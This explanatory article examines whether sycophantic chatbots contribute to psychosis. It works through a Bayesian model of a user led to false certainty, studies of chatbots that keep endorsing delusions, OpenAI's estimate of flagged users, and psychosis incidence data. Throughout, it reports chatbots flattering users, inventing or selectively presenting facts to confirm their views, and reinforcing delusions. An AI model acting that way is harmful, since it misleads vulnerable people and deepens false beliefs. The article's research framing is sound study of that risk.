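1. Beth states a view. She picks it at random according to her current belief, so at 50 percent she is equally likely to say that there is a plot or that there isn't.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts about the office, each of which is either suspicious or reassuring.
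3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the view she just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. Beth updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

In the model, 3/5 of facts look suspicious if there is a plot and 2/5 look suspicious if there isn't, so one suspicious fact is only weak evidence. For example, colleagues sometimes stop talking when someone walks in, whether or not they are plotting.

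Suppose Beth says that there is a plot, and the chatbot mentions a suspicious fact. Her new belief is

(0.5 × 3/5) ÷ (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

She is now 60 percent sure. Each suspicious fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5, so another suspicious fact would take her to 69 percent and a third to 77 percent. She passes 99 percent once she has heard 12 more suspicious facts than reassuring ones.

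With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happens, because when there is no plot, most of the facts are reassuring. With a sycophantic one, what she says affects which facts she gets. When she is 60 percent sure there is a plot, she is more likely to say so, which makes the chatbot more likely to give her another suspicious fact, and that makes her still more likely to say it again. The chatbot has no aim of convincing her, and would have agreed just as readily if she had said her colleagues were harmless.

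Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false view. For an impartial chatbot, the likelihoods above imply a rate below 1 percent. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, the rate was 50 percent. The other half became certain of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way early on. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users became certain of the false view than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real models are sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time.

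In the model, the problem shrinks but does not disappear when the chatbot says only true things, because it can still choose which facts to mention. When Beth says that there is a plot, the chatbot mentions a suspicious fact if at least one of the two facts is suspicious, which happens 64 percent of the time. When she says that there isn't, it mentions one only if both are suspicious, which happens 16 percent of the time.

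So while Beth is undecided, most of what she hears is reassuring. But once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the plot, she brings it up so often that most of what she hears supports it. Three suspicious facts in a row at the start would take her past that point. Given these likelihoods, about 15 percent of users would become certain of a plot that doesn't exist, even though the chatbot never told them anything false.

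Warning users also helps but does not solve the problem. The researchers modeled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much. This simulated user became certain of something false much less often than one without that knowledge. When 10 to 50 percent of the replies were sycophantic, however, it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. An extremely sycophantic chatbot was less dangerous because the user noticed the pattern and stopped relying on it. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot mixed flattery with honest information, and hardest when it flattered only by choosing which true facts to present.

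This is roughly what happened to Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, two men in well-known news stories. Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. The men's transcripts show that both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, and both continued to get worse.

### What the model leaves out

The model shows that a person can become nearly certain of something false by reasoning correctly about one-sided evidence, so people don't have to be gullible or ill to be misled in this way. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Chandra and colleagues chose the likelihoods for illustration and call them arbitrary.

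The model also assumes that Beth has no one else to talk to. The chatbot would have much less influence if her sister told her an honest fact about the office after each of its replies. The model therefore fits isolated users best, and it suggests that isolation could make chatbots more dangerous, as well as being an early symptom of psychosis.

False certainty is also not psychosis, because a delusion stays fixed despite the evidence, while the user in the model always responds to evidence. If she were 99 percent sure of the plot and then heard 12 reassuring facts from a source she trusted, her certainty would fall back to about 50 percent, but a person with a delusion would probably find a reason to dismiss all 12.

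The model also leaves out hallucinations, disorganized speech, lost sleep and mania. At most, it describes how someone could come to hold an idea strongly enough for an illness, or a week without sleep, to turn it into a delusion. It does not explain how that last step happens, which is what clinicians most want to understand.

### Influence in both directions

In Chandra and colleagues' model, only the user's belief changes, and the chatbot follows the same rule in every round. In Dohnány and colleagues' "bidirectional belief amplification", the chatbot's replies change too. Their account also relies on human weaknesses that an ideal reasoner lacks, such as the tendency to jump to conclusions and to treat a chatbot as a friend.

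In one simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. The conversation began with the user, a worker who had not been invited to lunch, wondering whether the team was excluding them. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. A chatbot message that was one point more paranoid predicted a user message about 0.37 points more paranoid, and the effect of user messages on chatbot messages was about 0.45 points.

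Some of this resulted from the study's design. Dohnány and colleagues told the simulated users how paranoid to be and told the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia.

Mehta and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the real logs of the 19 participants. They built a statistical model that used earlier messages to predict whether the next one would endorse a delusion. When they removed any influence of the chatbot on the user from the model, it fit the data much worse. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds that the user's next message would be delusional by a factor of about 1.5.

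The user had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded faster. The strongest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, and neither the mathematical model nor the word "sycophancy" fully describes this pattern. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going after the user has set it in motion. They recommend testing whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

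This is the closest anyone has come to showing in real patients' words that validation strengthens delusions, but it is not proof. The method checks whether chatbot messages help predict what the user writes later, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Chatbot messages should pass this test if they change what the user writes, but they can also pass it for other reasons.

A man who is becoming manic over a long night might tell a chatbot at two in the morning that his ideas about gravity feel important, which is odd but not delusional. The chatbot replies that he has overturned physics, and at three he writes the same thing. The chatbot's message came first and predicts his, but he might have written it by three even without the chatbot. The statistical model can't account for his mania because it includes only a label of "delusional" or "not delusional" for each message. The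 labels also record what people typed, not how strongly they believed it, so a user who grew more certain while repeating the same sentence would appear unchanged.

### Experiments on belief, and the ones nobody can run

Researchers could separate the chatbot's influence from that of the illness by randomly assigning the kind of replies each person gets. Such experiments exist, but they involve ordinary people and ordinary beliefs.

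*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot. In a typical task of this type, a person sees some numbers that fit a rule, guesses the rule, and looks at more examples. Someone who sees only examples that fit their guess can grow confident in a rule that is wrong. People who used a popular chatbot with its default behavior became more confident but got no closer to the right answer, much like people who were deliberately given confirming evidence. A 2025 study by Steve Rathje and others, which Dohnány and colleagues cite, reported that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence.

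These results are the best direct evidence that agreeable replies change what people believe. They support one part of Chandra and colleagues' model, since real people also seem to treat a chatbot's agreement as independent evidence. But a guess about a hidden rule matters little to the person who makes it, who may soon forget it, whereas Beth's belief about her colleagues is years old, frightens her and affects how she behaves at work.

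The effect might be larger in people prone to psychosis because, as Dohnány and colleagues note, people with psychosis may give too much weight to new information. It might be close to zero in someone whose delusion is already fixed, because there is no doubt left for the chatbot to remove. If so, replies would matter most in the months before a first episode, when few people are in treatment.

To settle the question, researchers would need to find people with early psychotic symptoms, randomly assign half to a chatbot that agreed with their suspicions and half to one that gently questioned them, and measure each person's conviction every week. No ethics committee should approve this experiment, because the researchers would be trying to make vulnerable people psychotic. Mehta and colleagues give this ethical problem as their reason for relying on statistics.

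Dohnány and colleagues call for controlled patient studies with ethical approval. Researchers could ethically try to reduce a risk that people already face. For example, they could recruit people who already talk to a chatbot every night and offer half of them, chosen at random, either a less sycophantic version or help with cutting down. If conviction fell faster in the group that got the less sycophantic version, ordinary replies had probably been keeping it high.

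Such a trial could show much more easily that chatbots maintain delusions than that they trigger a first psychosis. If a safer chatbot cut the two-year rate of psychotic disorders among people at clinical high risk from 22 to 18 percent, researchers would need to follow roughly 3,000 such people to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

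## Whether there are more cases than chance would produce

Trials of safer chatbots would take years. Counting cases of psychosis among chatbot users would be faster, but the count has to be compared with the number expected by chance. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and many of them will become psychotic while using one even if it has no effect on them. If chatbots set off psychosis, more people should be developing it than before.

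### Cases expected by coincidence

That number is the ordinary rate of new psychosis multiplied by the number of users. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in the fall of 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, whom Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. So the expected number is

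800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 new cases a year, or about 4,100 a week.

This estimate is rough, and the users' ages could change it a good deal. In a six-country study that Jongsma and colleagues included, the rate was 44.2 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. If every ChatGPT user were between 18 and 24, the expected number would be about 354,000 a year. Users' ages vary, but if they are younger on average than adults in general, the estimate of 213,000 is too low.

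Rates varied even more by country, from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in a study from the United States, which would mean between 50,000 and 720,000 cases a year. About four fifths of the studies in the review came from Europe and very few from Africa or Asia, so the right rate for a worldwide group of users is uncertain.

Rates vary partly because researchers count cases differently. Studies that search the records of a whole health system find more cases than studies that count patients arriving at a particular service. This may help explain why the figure from Oliver and colleagues quoted earlier, 0.43 percent of people over two years, is about eight times the pooled rate. That figure would give about 1.7 million cases a year. The pooled rate is more cautious to use here, and it still gives thousands of coincidental cases every week.

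In a Wall Street Journal interview summarized by the AI Incident Database, UCSF psychiatrist Joseph Pierre asked why a person would "just happen to coincidentally" become psychotic while using a chatbot. This coincidence is unlikely for any one user, whose chance of a first psychosis in a given week is about 1 in 200,000. But at that rate, about 4,000 of 800 million users would have a first psychosis each week by chance, and a reporter needs to find only a few of them.

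Pierre's question is harder to dismiss for patients like Ms. A, who became delusional during a night of nearly constant conversation, because far fewer people use chatbots that way. If 1 in 1,000 users does, that is 800,000 people, and about 213 of them would develop psychosis in a year at the ordinary rate. If doctors found 2,000 such patients, the ordinary rate could not explain them. But nobody knows how many people talk to chatbots all night or how many of them become psychotic. People who are already becoming ill are also more likely than others to be awake, so the rate in this group could be higher than usual even if chatbots had no effect.

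### OpenAI's 0.07 percent

The largest published number comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that around 0.07 percent of users "active in a given week", and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* converted the percentages into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week.

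Some press reports misstated what the 0.07 percent figure covers. MyJoyOnline included suicidal thoughts in it, but OpenAI counted those separately and estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The categories overlap because one person can show signs of several problems.

To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, which it calls taxonomies, and clinicians reviewed the definitions. The mental health guide covers psychosis, mania and "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

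False alarms could account for much of the total. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users each week, they would make up about 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users. OpenAI did not publish the error rate. It reported that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable, but judging a reply is different from judging whether a user is psychotic. The system must also miss some people, such as someone with severe delusions who asks ChatGPT only for recipes.

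Dividing 1.8 million messages by 560,000 people gives about three flagged messages each, although the percentages behind these figures are rounded and the true average could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5. Most of these people were therefore probably not spending whole nights in openly delusional conversation, unless the system flags only the most obvious messages in a long exchange.

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week and the 4,100 new cases expected by coincidence count different things, so the ratio between them, more than 100, doesn't show how much ChatGPT increases psychosis. A new case counts once, in the week when it begins, whereas OpenAI's system can flag the same person every week for years. It also flags people who have been ill since before chatbots existed, and people with mania but no psychosis. If 1 percent of users, or 8 million people, had a psychotic or bipolar disorder,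 and 7 percent of them showed signs in a given week, they would account for all 560,000 even if ChatGPT had harmed no one. The figure is equally consistent with ChatGPT having harmed many of them, because OpenAI did not estimate how these people would have been without it.

Bergson and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's. They found that 0.013 percent of mental health patients at Vanderbilt had a recorded psychosis that chatbot use had made worse. But this is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are weekly shares of users and messages, whether or not ChatGPT made anyone worse. The similarity between 0.013 percent of patients and OpenAI's 0.01 percent of messages is a coincidence.

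OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, and Bergson and colleagues still cited this one in October 2026. A newer estimate might not reveal a trend, because the company warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its methods and that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

### Why more reports need not mean more illness

Reports of AI-associated psychosis have become more common. According to the University of Michigan Medical School, Stephan Taylor, who has treated psychosis for decades, was surprised by how fast they increased. But as with the hospital notes, wider chatbot use and more questions from doctors increase the number of reports, and so does press attention.

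These factors multiply. In an invented example, a clinic sees 100 new patients with psychosis every year. In the first year, 20 of them use chatbots and the doctors ask one in ten patients about it, so they record two cases of chatbot use. Two years later, 50 of the patients use chatbots and the doctors ask four in ten, so they record 20. The number of recorded cases has risen tenfold, although the clinic sees the same number of patients and no chatbot has harmed any of them. If newspapers also go from covering one in ten recorded cases to half, the number of published cases rises fiftyfold.

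Hospitals are more likely to start a study if their staff have already noticed a cluster of cases, so the hospitals that publish counts may not be typical. Psychiatric News reported that staff at Vanderbilt had noticed such a cluster. John Torous's clinic in Boston saw no wave of these patients, so it had less reason to look for cases.

Reports also miss cases, so real illness could have risen underneath the increase, but the reports can't show whether it did.

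### Psychosis rates before and after ChatGPT

A better approach is to count everyone who develops psychosis, without asking whether they used a chatbot. The count would then depend much less on doctors' awareness of "AI psychosis". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a large effect should appear as a rise in new cases after that.

In *First-Episode Psychosis incidence pre-, during, and post-COVID-19 pandemic*, Quattrone, Petkari and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of people referred to early intervention services in four boroughs of South London. They identified 3,752 first episodes of psychosis over six years.

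| Year (March to February) | First episodes | Rate per 100,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 537 | 58.7 |
| 2019/20 | 655 | 71.6 |
| 2020/21 | 709 | 77.5 |
| 2021/22 | 705 | 77.1 |
| 2022/23 | 611 | 66.8 |
| 2023/24 | 535 | 58.5 |

The rate fell during ChatGPT's first 15 months and ended where it had started. This makes a large early effect in South London unlikely, but the decline from the pandemic peak could have hidden a small one. The data stop in February 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots and GPT-4o had not yet come out. The study also dates an episode by when the patient first came to psychiatric services, which can be months after the psychosis began.

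The first two rows of the table are a reason for caution in interpreting any future rise. The rate rose by 22 percent between 2018/19 and 2019/20, and the second of those years ended before Britain's first lockdown. If the same rise had happened between 2023 and 2025, many people would have blamed chatbots.

In Ontario, researchers found a rise that lasted much longer. uOttawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 increased by 60 percent between 1997 and 2023, while rates at ages 21 to 50 were stable or fell. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT was released. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* reports that people born in 2000 to 2004 were about twice as likely to have a diagnosis by age 20 as people born in 1975 to 1979. Most of the younger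 group turned 20 before chatbots were in wide use.

The cause of the Ontario rise is unknown. Daniel Myran, one of the researchers, called substance use, including cannabis and stimulants, "a leading possibility" in Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026). Ontario also expanded its services for early psychosis, which would lead to earlier diagnoses. *Psychosis Soars in Younger Generations* reports, however, that the researchers did not think better detection could explain the whole increase.

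The rise in diagnoses in Ontario will make an effect of chatbots harder to detect, because the young people who were already being diagnosed more often are also among the heaviest users of AI. The rise was also much steeper for unspecified psychosis than for schizophrenia and related disorders. Unspecified psychosis was the most common diagnosis among the Vanderbilt patients whose chatbot use had made them worse. So if more young Canadians are diagnosed with unspecified psychosis in 2026 than in 2022, the increase may only continue a decades-old trend.

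Becker's Behavioral Health's *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* (2026) reports more recent figures for American emergency departments from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Schizophrenia and related disorders accounted for 412 of every 100,000 emergency visits in January 2026 and 408 in April. Anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and trauma-related disorders all increased over the same months.

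This is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short period, and chatbots were already popular when it began. As the CDC's *Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits* explains, the rate is a share of all emergency visits, so it can fall when more people come in with the flu. It also counts visits rather than new patients, so someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years may be counted several times.

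New York City (2026) found that mental health visits after which the patient went home were stable from 2016 to 2023. These visits cover all mental health problems and exclude patients whom the hospital admitted, who probably include many of the people having a first psychosis.

No published study seems to have compared rates of first-episode psychosis before November 2022 with rates in 2025 or 2026, when chatbot use was much heavier. The CDC's monthly data and the London records could eventually allow that comparison.

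### How large an effect would have to be

Even up-to-date national figures could miss an effect that harmed thousands of people. Emergency visits are an especially insensitive measure because there are already so many. According to the CDC's *QuickStats*, American adults made 4.0 emergency visits per 1,000 people a year for schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders not due to mood from 2017 to 2019. That is about 1.04 million visits a year among roughly 260 million adults.

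If half of those adults use chatbots, and chatbots double their risk of a first psychosis, the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 implies about 35,000 additional new patients a year. If each made one emergency visit, total visits would rise by only about 3 percent, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary yearly variation.

Counting new diagnoses works better than counting everyone with psychosis, because people who have been ill for years far outnumber new cases. The percentage rise in new cases equals the share of adults whose risk goes up multiplied by the percentage increase in their risk. For example, if chatbots raise the risk of half of all adults by 40 percent, new cases rise by 20 percent.

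The next table shows how much chatbots would have to multiply people's risk to produce a 5 or 20 percent rise in national cases. Twenty percent is about the size of the unexplained jump in South London. A whole country's rate probably varies less than that of four boroughs, so a 5 percent rise might be noticeable in a country with very good records.

| Share of adults affected | Risk multiplied by, for a 5% rise | Risk multiplied by, for a 20% rise |
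|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 2 | 5 |
| 1% | 6 | 21 |

If chatbots raised the risk of psychosis only for the 1 percent of adults who use them most intensely, they would have to multiply that group's risk by six to raise the national total by even 5 percent. The table assumes that these people started with an average risk. If they were already more vulnerable than most, a smaller multiple would produce the same rise.

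At the pooled rate, the United States would have about 69,000 new cases a year, so a 5 percent rise would add about 3,500 people and a 20 percent rise about 14,000. A rise of that size could go unnoticed in national figures, even though it would involve far more people than the few dozen patients clinicians have described. A much larger rise would be hard to miss. If chatbots had tripled the risk for half of all adults, the number of new patients would have doubled, and clinics for early psychosis would be turning people away.

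### Studies that could detect an effect

To find a smaller effect, researchers need to know how much each person uses chatbots. They could recruit people who are well, measure their use, and see who develops psychosis. Because psychosis is rare, they would need about 180,000 people, half of them heavy users, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of risk within a year.

Researchers could study far fewer people if they recruited those at clinical high risk of psychosis. About 500 would be enough to detect an increase in the two-year rate of psychotic disorders from 22 to 33 percent among heavy users. But the result would apply only to people who already had symptoms, so it could not show whether chatbots endanger anyone else.

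In either study, the heavy users might be lonelier, sleep worse or take more drugs than the light users. Researchers would have to measure these things at the start and compare heavy and light users who were otherwise similar. They should also measure them again every few months, because lost sleep that follows heavier use may be part of the harm, and the analysis shouldn't adjust for it.

Researchers could also compare how much a patient used a chatbot in the two weeks before the first psychotic symptoms with how much the same patient used it three months earlier. Genes and childhood can't explain a difference between the two periods, but a developing illness can. Adam, who was going to become ill anyway, would also have used his chatbot more as he got worse.

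The comparison is more convincing when use changes for a reason unrelated to the patient's health. For example, Beth might be unable to talk to her chatbot for two weeks because her phone broke. If she becomes less certain of the plot during those weeks and more certain after the repair, the chatbot is a plausible reason, since her illness didn't cause the interruption. One patient could improve by chance, but the same pattern in 200 patients would be strong evidence that chatbots keep delusions going.

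Companies create much larger interruptions when they change their models. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. If the earlier replies had been making many users worse, the share of users its system flagged each week should have fallen over the following months. OpenAI could check this by applying the same definitions before and after the update. The drop might be small, since many of those users would be ill whatever ChatGPT replied, but with hundreds of millions of users even a small drop would be measurable.

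Outside researchers don't have that data, so they need patients to share their conversations. The UCSF and Stanford study described earlier would link those conversations to treatment records, which should help establish whether heavy use or symptoms came first.

The study's main aim is prediction, though. Karthik Sarma told López González that he hopes to find markers in the logs that show who is in an acute crisis or about to enter one. Companies could use such markers to restrict a user's access or, for children, to alert parents. Like Pierre's red flags, a marker could be useful even if it doesn't cause the crisis.

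To learn whether the conversations caused the crisis, the researchers would also need logs from people who stayed well. Suppose 80 percent of patients had received replies that endorsed a strange idea in the month before they became ill. This would be alarming if only 5 percent of similar users who stayed well had received such replies, but much less so if 75 percent had. The best comparison would be among people with the same early symptoms and the same amount of chatbot use, some of whom happened to use a less agreeable model.
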